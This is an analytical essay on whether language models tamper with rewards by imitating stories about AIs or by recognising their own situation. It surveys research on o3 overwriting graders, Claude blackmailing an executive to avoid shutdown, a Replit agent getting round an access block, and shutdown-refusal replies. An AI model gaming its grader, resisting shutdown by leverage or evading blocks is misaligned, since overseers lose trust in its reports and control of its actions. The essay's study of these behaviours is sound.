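# Whether Trope Imitation and Self-Location Are Really Distinct for Text-Trained Models

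## Reward tampering and the two explanations of it

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system changes the process that computes its reward instead of doing the task its designers wanted the reward to measure. Language models sometimes do this when they work on programming tasks. One explanation is trope imitation, in which the model continues a pattern from the many stories and essays people have written about AIs that seize their own reward. Another is self-location, in which the model represents itself as a particular trained system with a particular scoring process, and acts on that. Because a language model seems to get both the stories and the facts about AI systems from the same human text, self-location may be only a special case of trope imitation.

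### How a language model comes to have a reward

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Developers feed the model the opening of a document, such as a news article or code, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its prediction of the text that comes next. They repeat this over a very large corpus. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

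Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked answer to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. Another example is a short story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue it well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with a large stock of characters as well as facts, including real and fictional AIs.

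A base model can already respond like an assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant's conversation. Developers want more dependable behavior, so they add post-training, which uses example dialogues, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely. For programming tasks, the grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code. The score, called the reward, determines how training changes the model, but the model need never see it.

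### Reward tampering and wireheading

The standard analysis of reward tampering, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), predates today's language models. It separates the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent could tamper with the reward function by rewriting this formula so that rocks counted in its favour. It could also feed the unchanged formula false information about what is in the goal area, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate kind of tampering, with the function's input. Both kinds would raise the observed reward without moving any diamonds.

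Everitt and colleagues count behavior as reward tampering only if it interferes with the reward process itself, which excludes exploiting a badly chosen formula. In a well-known early case of such exploitation, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. The game calculated the boat's score correctly, but its scoring rules were poor.

"Wireheading" is an older and looser word for this interference. Everitt and colleagues' examples of it include a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and let the rats switch it on by pressing a button. The rats pressed it and forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process and counts it as a subset of "reward hacking", which covers every way of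 scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Many writers use the broader term "reward hacking" even when they mean tampering.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event (a goal it has as a means to reward) if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Tampering with a scoring program within the agent's reach meets both conditions. But their argument concerns agents that optimise observed reward, and reinforcement learning may not turn a language model into such an agent. The dispute over the following example depends largely on whether it does.

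A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose one has to make a slow program faster, and the file that times the program and computes the agent's reward is on the same machine. The agent finds the file, edits it so that any program gets the highest reward, and submits its work.

This is a simplified version of behaviour described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which evaluates new AI models. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 replaced the evaluator of a programming problem with one that always returned a perfect score. METR found cheating of some kind in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs across one suite of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in a second suite, and on one task there o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common in the second suite because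 the model could see the whole scoring function.

Ignorance of the user's wishes is a poor explanation for at least some of these runs. After o3 produced a cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions also did little to stop the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) reprints METR's figures for a task on which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The figure was still 80 per cent when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, and 70 per cent when it explained that the code would go to researchers working on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. METR made only 20 runs with each prompt, so the differences between these figures mean little, but o3 clearly kept planning to cheat in most runs despite the instructions.

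Unlike in the example, the scores in METR's cases were not used for training, so raising them could not bring o3 any reward. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried this over to tests that resembled training. The cheating has since become more elaborate. Rogero's survey runs up to July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

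### Two explanations of the edited file

On the trope-imitation account, the agent edits the file because that is what AIs do in the texts it learned from. Its corpus contains fiction and commentary in which a machine gets hold of its own reward (the wireheading trope). Post-training then casts the model as an AI, so when it can reach a scoring file, the trope makes editing that file a likely next step. Marks and colleagues defend the general view behind this account, that an AI assistant is something like a character the model simulates, with traits drawn from characters in the corpus. When they began a reply for the model Claude Opus 4 with the first words of a private thought about a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock goal of the runaway AI in depictions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in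 Claude's post-training would have encouraged it. However, they cued the model to tell a story with those opening words, and the coding agent gets no such cue. They also say they are unsure how fully their view explains what assistants do.

On the self-location account, the agent edits the file because it has applied general knowledge to its own case. It represents that training procedures score models, that it is such a model, and that this file computes the score for this attempt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with older research on ape language, describes the difference as one between third-party and first-party understanding. A model with third-party understanding may have a lot of information about how people evaluate language models. It shows first-party understanding when its behavior depends on whether it is being evaluated itself. On this account,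 the agent would still edit the file if the corpus contained no stories about AIs, provided it had learned enough about graders and its own position.

The best evidence for something like the second account comes from an experiment on beliefs about graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved intermediate versions of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained copies of them further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other set, these preferences are reversed. The copies then faced a programming task that made them choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set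 and 9 per cent after the second. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour therefore came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader as reinforcement learning went on.

Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of the documents because a model could copy behaviour it found there, and the result would then reveal nothing about whether it pursues reward. This precaution rules out copying from the new documents, but not the influence of older stories in the pretraining corpus. A model that had learned from those stories that AIs chase reward might also respond to a new fact about what the grader rewards. The increase from the early version to the late one is some evidence for self-location, since both versions had the same pretraining, but reinforcement learning might have strengthened a reward-chasing character that came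 from the corpus.

Both accounts may be wrong about a particular case. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can take actions that reliably lead to high reward without representing reward at all. METR's explanation of o3 requires only a habit of this kind. If reinforcement learning built such a habit from scratch, the model would be neither imitating a story nor using knowledge about itself, and this is probably true of some real instances of file-editing.

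### What the choice decides about embedded agency

Much of the theory of rational agents treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent dualistic and compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and never has to wonder whether something in the game will alter the player. An embedded agent is part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same material, so it has to reason about itself as one more physical system.

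The usual specimen of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. At step *k* it chooses its action by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program, a guess about how the environment works, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum is over the programs that would output the observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the agent's actions *a*. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length ℓ(*q*), so shorter programs count for more. The rest of the rule averages over the observations and rewards that could follow each action, up to a final step *m*, and selects the action with the greatest expected total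 reward.

AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, because every *q* is a computable program and AIXI is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses no longer include the true environment, so theoretical results that assume they do don't apply. Bensinger (2014) describes another consequence in *The Problem with AIXI*. AIXI could learn to predict what a camera pointed at its own memory chips will show, but it would still treat its future choices as independent of those chips. It would therefore have no proper way to represent that an anvil dropped on them could corrupt its memory or end its reasoning.

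People disagree about how deep this failure goes. One commenter on Bensinger's essay suggested that several computable agents similar to AIXI, left in a room to watch one another, might work out that they are the same kind of machine and that anvils are bad for them. Bensinger conceded in the same discussion that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually develop one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct repair, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. It notes that researchers had usually assumed this variant fails without proving it, and the results for it are mixed.

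The search for a better design is called naturalized induction, which means learning about the world in a way that counts the learner among the physical things in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Nate Soares, describes the task as using sensory data to infer a universe that both contains and computes the agent.

The coding agent alters its reward, but this does not show that it solves the problem by representing itself as inside the world. AIXI stands outside its world and can still treat its reward as something in the world that it could alter. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, and they conclude that AIXI would try to take control of the button. The button is part of the environment, so AIXI's hypotheses can describe it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011)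 sets out a similar argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A reinforcement learner gets a reward of 1 at every step with the box and a lower average reward without it, so it uses the box. Ring and Orseau's argument is not a complete proof, but it covers AIXI, which they define as a special case of such a learner.

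Tampering alone, then, is weak evidence of an embedded self-model. Everitt and colleagues allow that reward tampering can be viewed as an issue of embedded agency, because people often consider the reward process part of the agent. But this concerns where the agent's boundary lies and leaves open what the agent represents. Better evidence would be tampering that makes sense only for something that training can change. For example, an agent might edit the scoring file because a low score would lead the training procedure to alter its goals. AIXI could not act for that reason, because it cannot represent its own decision-making as something that events can change. Højmark and colleagues recognise this motive of seeking a grader's approval to avoid modification, but they deliberately use a measure that does not separate it from seeking approval for its own sake.

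Fiction makes the evidence hardest to interpret in cases of reward tampering, because it is full of machines that resist being switched off or rewritten. A model could copy this behavior from a book, but the same behavior would also be the best evidence that an agent treats itself as a changeable part of the world. If the model is copying, it may have no more of a self-model than AIXI has, and researchers in embedded agency learn little from it.

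The question of whether trope imitation differs from self-location has at least three possible answers. They may differ in accuracy, because the tropes describe imaginary machines while a model that has located itself gets the facts about itself right. They may instead differ in whether the self-description depends on the model's actual situation, so that it counts as self-location only if a different situation would have produced a different description. Or there may be no observable difference, and "imitation" and "self-location" are two descriptions of the same behaviour.

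## What it is to imitate a trope

A coding agent that edits its scoring file "because AIs do that in stories" could be continuing a scene, playing a character, or applying to itself something it has learned about how AIs behave. These require different amounts of self-knowledge, and the third already involves a weak form of self-location.

### Three things called imitation

A model continues a scene when it treats its prompt as the opening of a document and writes what would probably come next. Suppose the prompt describes a lonely computer, a careless engineer and an unprotected scoring file. The most likely next paragraph may well have the computer open the file. If the model's output goes to a command line, a real file changes, even though the model has only continued a story as an author would. Nothing in this process identifies the model with the computer in the story, since the model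 could just as easily have written the engineer's next line.

Playing a character takes more consistency, because the model's words and actions have to fit one figure's traits even in situations that no story describes. Marks and colleagues view an assistant as a character of this kind, which the model simulates. The character doesn't have to be an AI. For example, a model that gave its coding agent the traits of a dishonest student might edit the scoring file much as such a student would alter a grade. The model has to keep track of which character it is playing, but it can do that without representing what it is itself.

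A model can also learn a generalisation from its corpus, for example that AIs resist being switched off, and act on it. The generalisation helps the model predict what an AI in a news report will do, but it affects the model's own actions only if the model also treats itself as an AI. This is self-classification, which means putting oneself in a class without knowing which member one is or what situation one is in. The model need not spell out the generalisation or the self-classification, but this kind of imitation requires both.

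A model can therefore imitate a trope and locate itself at the same time. If it resists shutdown because it takes itself to be an AI and expects AIs to resist shutdown, it is imitating a trope and has located itself in a weak sense. Reward tampering usually requires more than this, because an agent can't identify the file that computes its own reward just from expectations about AIs in general.

In practice the three are hard to tell apart. Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, and a model could take this as a fact about itself or as an instruction to play a part. But there is some evidence that learning an expectation and applying it to oneself are separate steps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The models then answered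 differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was not fully attached to the Claude character, and they found the same gap in a finished product, Claude Opus 4.5.

A model's behaviour may also depend on which class it puts itself in. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that misbehaviour learned from text could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the corpus depicts those much more darkly. If that is right, a model's conduct could change without any new training text if it reclassified itself.

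### The texts behind one refusal

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to find which training passages lay behind particular replies. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a given passage had slightly more weight in training:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top \, \mathbf{H}^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star)$$

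Here *z* is the passage, θ* is the trained model's parameters, and *f* measures how probable the reply is under the model. The rightmost term describes how *L*, the model's prediction error on the passage, changes with the parameters. The matrix **H** describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse converts the rightmost term into an estimated shift in the parameters. The first term converts that shift into a change in the reply's probability. A high score means that giving the passage more weight in training would make the reply more likely.

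Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an assistant, told that an experiment is over and asked whether it consents to being shut down, refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passage that most influenced this reply came from a novel in which the spaceship computer HAL seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. The next most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. A separate search, limited to passages that shared distinctive words with the exchange, ranked highest an account of chronic illness in which the writer's body, brain and bowels argue through a miserable day. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in the three passages, a wish to go on living or operating when the end may be near.

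By contrast, the twenty most influential passages for a smaller model, with 810 million parameters, all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli coalition that had no right to "continue existing". If these scores are roughly right, the small model seems to have picked up only the vocabulary, and trope imitation needs a model large enough to represent the trope.

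Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Their evidence doesn't settle which kind of imitation it is. The HAL passage could support any of the three kinds, but the passage about a man in a desert can't teach a model how AIs behave. If the desert passage contributed, the assistant's refusal drew partly on a much wider pattern, in which anything that can speak wants to go on existing.

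*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) argues that text predicting bad behaviour from AIs could help to cause it, and cites the HAL passage as evidence. In a comment, Bronson Schoen objected that the essay leaves out the desert passage ranked just below, which he takes to indicate that the model understands self-preservation without any fiction about AIs. The omission matters, but the HAL passage still ranked first, so the ranking gives some support to both views.

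It can't support much more than that, and removing the HAL novel from the corpus might have changed nothing. Grosse and colleagues computed the scores on the pretrained model, but a fine-tuned assistant (one with further training on a smaller dataset) wrote the reply. They searched only a fraction of the corpus and found that influence is generally spread over many passages. Their method also approximates the effects of small changes around the finished model, so it may miss how training formed a disposition.

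### Training models on more or less text about AI

A more direct test is to change the corpus and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on 50 billion tokens of better-chosen text in midtraining, a shorter final stage of base-model training.

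Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data and 8 per cent of the midtraining data, and replaced them with other documents. They trained further models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, including mock research papers, news articles and film summaries, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and act either badly or well. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. Some versions included them throughout training, others only during midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage at the end. They also added the documents about well-behaved AIs to the filtered text.

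The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show results on the article questions after post-training, first with only instructions for answering and then with "You are an AI assistant" added.

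| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, instructions only | Post-trained, "AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary + bad AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary + bad AIs, midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary + bad AIs, at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
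| Ordinary + good AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Ordinary + good AIs, midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary + good AIs, at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Filtered + good AIs, throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| Filtered + good AIs, midtraining | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Filtered + good AIs, at the end | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 14.5 |

The synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs cut the base models' misaligned choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent or less, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. When documents about badly behaved AIs were spread through the whole of training, they raised the figure only to 51 per cent and did not change the results on the textbook questions. They had a large effect only when they came late in training.

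Filtering, the condition that bears most directly on the stories people have written, lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. But the blocklist included the names of AI companies and ordinary technical terms such as "large language model" and "transformer", as well as HAL 9000 and Skynet. The filtered model therefore lost most of the tropes and most of the facts it could have used to work out what it is, so either explanation would predict a drop in misaligned choices.

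The size of the drop is also uncertain. A model that picked its answers by position alone would score 50 per cent, because Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text scored close to that and had the strongest tendency to favour one position. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect a weaker grasp of the test rather than a more negative view of AIs. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the gap.

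Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations followed by training on preferences. The benefit of the good-AI documents mostly survived it, but the harm from the bad-AI documents lasted only when those documents came late in training. After post-training, the model trained on bad-AI documents throughout made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Simple imitation would not predict this result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and suppress.

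The last two columns offer a rough test of self-classification. When the post-trained model had learned from ordinary text, telling it that it was an AI assistant raised its misaligned choices from 35 to 41 per cent, and from 29 to 39 per cent on the textbook questions. The same label raised the filtered model's scores by only about one point on each set. This is the pattern to expect if ordinary text teaches a model what AIs do and the label leads the model to apply that expectation to itself.

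This evidence is limited because some of the questions already imply that the reader is an AI, so even the condition with no label contained cues. The label also had the opposite effect on three models from other developers that Tice and colleagues tested for comparison. Llama-2's misaligned choices, for example, fell from 44 per cent to 30. Those models had been through different post-training, which may have led them to associate AI assistants with better behaviour. If so, the label brings out whatever the model associates with AI assistants by the end of its training.

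Fiction had surprisingly little effect in a side experiment by Tice and colleagues. They added AI characters to public-domain novels, such as a cheerful and steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. They also wrote stories about a virtuous entity known only by an invented marker, then told the model it was that entity. Both sets of stories worked far less well than the documents that described AIs' choices directly. The stories with the invented marker did give better results than ordinary training, which might mean that a model can apply an expectation about any class it is told it belongs to. However, these models had also learned from filtered text, which reduces misaligned choices even without stories.

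Tice and colleagues point out that stories spend many words on scenery and other characters, and that the non-fiction documents they used closely resembled the test. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too small to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to the design of a successor AI. Still, if plain statements about what AIs do have more effect than stories, then "trope imitation" is a slightly misleading name, since much of the behavior may come from something closer to belief.

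A multiple-choice test also measures what a model predicts more than what it does. Tice and colleagues designed theirs to show how a model expects an AI assistant to behave, and their models could not carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examined a more capable model. The researchers trained three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version learned from 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, one from the same number about bad AIs, and one from neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

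On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. The gap mostly disappeared on more varied tests. On seven tests in chat form, the good-AI and bad-AI versions usually scored about the same. The good-AI version did better on a blackmail scenario, but the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version that had read neither set, so OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have helped.

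The tests closest to reward tampering were programming problems that no honest solution could pass, so any model that passed had cheated. They were part of a group of agent tests, across which the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. But this is the most relevant evidence so far for the case of the coding agent that edits its scoring file, and it suggests that what a model has read about AIs matters less than its reinforcement learning.

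### Where Claude's blackmail came from

The best-known claim that a story caused an AI to misbehave concerns blackmail. In a test scenario, Claude works for a fictional company and learns from company email that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

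In May 2026 the company said where it thought the behaviour came from. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes it as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further, reporting that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. In the more cautiously worded technical post, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and they did no tracing of the kind Grosse and colleagues attempted.

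They considered three possible causes. Their training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Blackmail might have been a side effect of other training, such as training for capability. Or post-training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation, because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail scenario Claude acts on its own with tools. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misbehaviour, which counts against the first explanation. But the runs they describe used tasks aimed at harmlessness, and so provide little evidence about whether training for capability contributed.

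According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and falls back on its expectations of how an AI assistant would behave in one. This combines continuing a scene with applying an expectation. In a related test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name than when it was called Claude. They infer that the model behaves worse when it detaches from the character that safety training gave it. The effect of the name shows that character matters, but misbehaviour was still common under the name Claude, so something else must also contribute.

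Their main evidence about pretraining comes from adding text. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, and then on a generic set of conversations. Misbehaviour fell substantially, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable, or because the stories included a character's reasons as well as its actions.

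These results show that text about AIs can reduce blackmail, but not that such text caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this reduced misbehaviour across three test scenarios from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would still be implausible to conclude that Claude had blackmailed people because it had read too little good advice.

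To establish where the behaviour came from, someone would have to remove the suspected stories and retrain the model, and none of the experiments in the post does this. Even if the behaviour comes from pretraining, it could come from other texts in the corpus. Human characters blackmail people in plenty of thrillers, and essays on AI safety explain why an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown. A sample of Claude's reasoning in the post sounds more like the essays than like HAL. The scenario gives Claude the goal of serving American interests, and Claude argues that it could no longer serve them after being decommissioned, so it needs to use the affair as leverage. A model could take that argument from a text or derive it from the goal and the facts in the emails.

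### Whether post-training drowns out the stories

The AI Futures Project publishes scenarios about advanced AI and has a stake in this question, because critics have told it that those scenarios might be self-fulfilling. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining has only a minor influence on how a finished model behaves. The post, written when Claude 4 was current, observes that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained and not like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, an interest few fictional robots have.

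The post describes an agent on the programming platform Replit that edited a file after being told not to, and wrote a separate script to get round the block when the company cut off its access. AI Futures Project attributes this kind of behaviour to training that rewards success on hard tasks, and expects such training to matter more as companies do more of it. It accepts that models can fulfil prophecies about themselves in experiments, as with planted documents about reward hacking, but says this usually requires very prominent documents and little later training against the behaviour.

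Later experiments mostly support this for stories about bad AIs. In Tice and colleagues' study, such documents caused lasting harm only when they were concentrated near the end of pretraining, not when they were scattered through it. OpenAI's reinforcement learning largely erased the difference between the effects of good and bad documents. The lasting benefit of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents is harder to reconcile with the objection, because they still had a large effect when spread through all of pretraining. But those documents made up 1 per cent of the corpus and matched many of the test questions, so they were far more prominent than any real novel would be.

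The objection is weakest in situations that post-training barely covers. A reader argues in a comment under the post that a model falls back on characters from pretraining once a situation is different enough from its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in essentially the same way, and this explanation is compatible with post-training dominating everywhere else. It also suggests that the wireheading trope explains reward tampering less well than it explains blackmail. Models get a great deal of reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automated graders, so a coding agent that can access a scoring file is in a familiar situation.

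A further difficulty for trope imitation is that a model can have a character in its repertoire without playing it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. The harmful training had strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and "jailbreak" personas (characters that ignore the assistant's rules), and weakened features for refusing requests and for identifying as an assistant.

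Some of these features could cause misbehaviour on their own. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened one of them in a well-behaved model, 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They also ran a million web documents through the models to find out what activates such features. The strongest activations came from descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political writing. Villains in general seem to matter more here than villainous AIs. Tice and colleagues' results support this, since their filtered model became broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice even though its earlier training data contained almost nothing about AI.

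Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. They selected human-written texts that strongly activated the features, tidied them up and paired each with an invented user request. At most 4.6 per cent of answers became misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. They also had a language model write new requests and replies based on the same documents. Fine-tuning on these made up to 10.4 per cent of answers misaligned, and fewer than a tenth were incoherent. With replies based on randomly chosen documents, only 4 per cent of answers were misaligned in the same model with the same settings. The villainous content therefore made a difference, but only after a language model had rewritten it as an assistant's replies.

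Human-written text may have failed partly because its style did not suit models trained to answer requests. The features respond to villain stories, but this doesn't prove that such stories created them, particularly as the developers have not published the models' actual training data. But Vetter and colleagues offer an interpretation that fits both results, which is that fine-tuning links a villain the model has already learned to the role of assistant, rather than teaching it a new one. The reverse also seems to work. In a Llama model that had learned to give harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23 per cent to under 2. Both the villain and the helpful assistant come from the corpus, and the model's conduct seems to depend on which one it treats as its own role.

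## What it is to locate oneself

A model can have complete information about a role without treating the role as its own. Philosophers studied this difference decades before language models existed, mostly through examples of people who know a great deal about someone but don't realise they are that person.

### The torn sack and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

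An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls this "I" essential because no other way of referring to him explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes that he is John Perry. Even a belief about the right person can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose Perry had seen a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle and, not recognising himself, had pointed and said, truly, "He is making a mess." Perry would have pushed his cart faster to catch the man.

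Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could mark all the same sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts, but each believes something about a different person.

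*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) makes a similar point with two gods who live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every true proposition about their world, including that a god on the tallest mountain throws manna. Lewis argues that each could still be ignorant of which god he is.

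The argument depends on exact definitions. For Lewis, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those where it is true, and a property is a set of possible individuals, namely those that have it. Each proposition *p* has a matching property, which is the property of living in a world where *p* is true:

$$P_p = \{x : w(x) \in p\}$$

Here *w*(*x*) is the world that *x* inhabits. The gods inhabit the same world, so any property of this kind belongs to both of them or to neither. Only one of them lives on the tallest mountain, so that property matches no proposition, and a god could know every proposition without knowing whether he lives there. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, which he calls belief *de se*. Believing a proposition is the special case in which the property belongs to everyone in a world or to no one in it.

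The case closest to that of a text-trained model is Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, which Lewis borrows. Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is in. He can learn more and more about what kind of world he lives in by reading, but reading alone isn't enough for him to work out where in that world he is. He also needs to see the shelves around him. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person has this view, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can conclude that he is Lingens and is on the sixth floor. But he has to start from a belief about his own view, which he didn't get from a book.

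A base model's corpus is like a very large library, and it may contain detailed accounts of similar models. The model could have a complete third-person description of the world, including itself, its training and its grader, and still not know which of the things described it was. To work that out, it needs something like Lingens's view of the shelves, which gives him information about his own surroundings. The model could use its prompt, the files it opens and the output of its commands, or training could dispose it to treat certain descriptions as descriptions of itself.

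### Whether these beliefs are special

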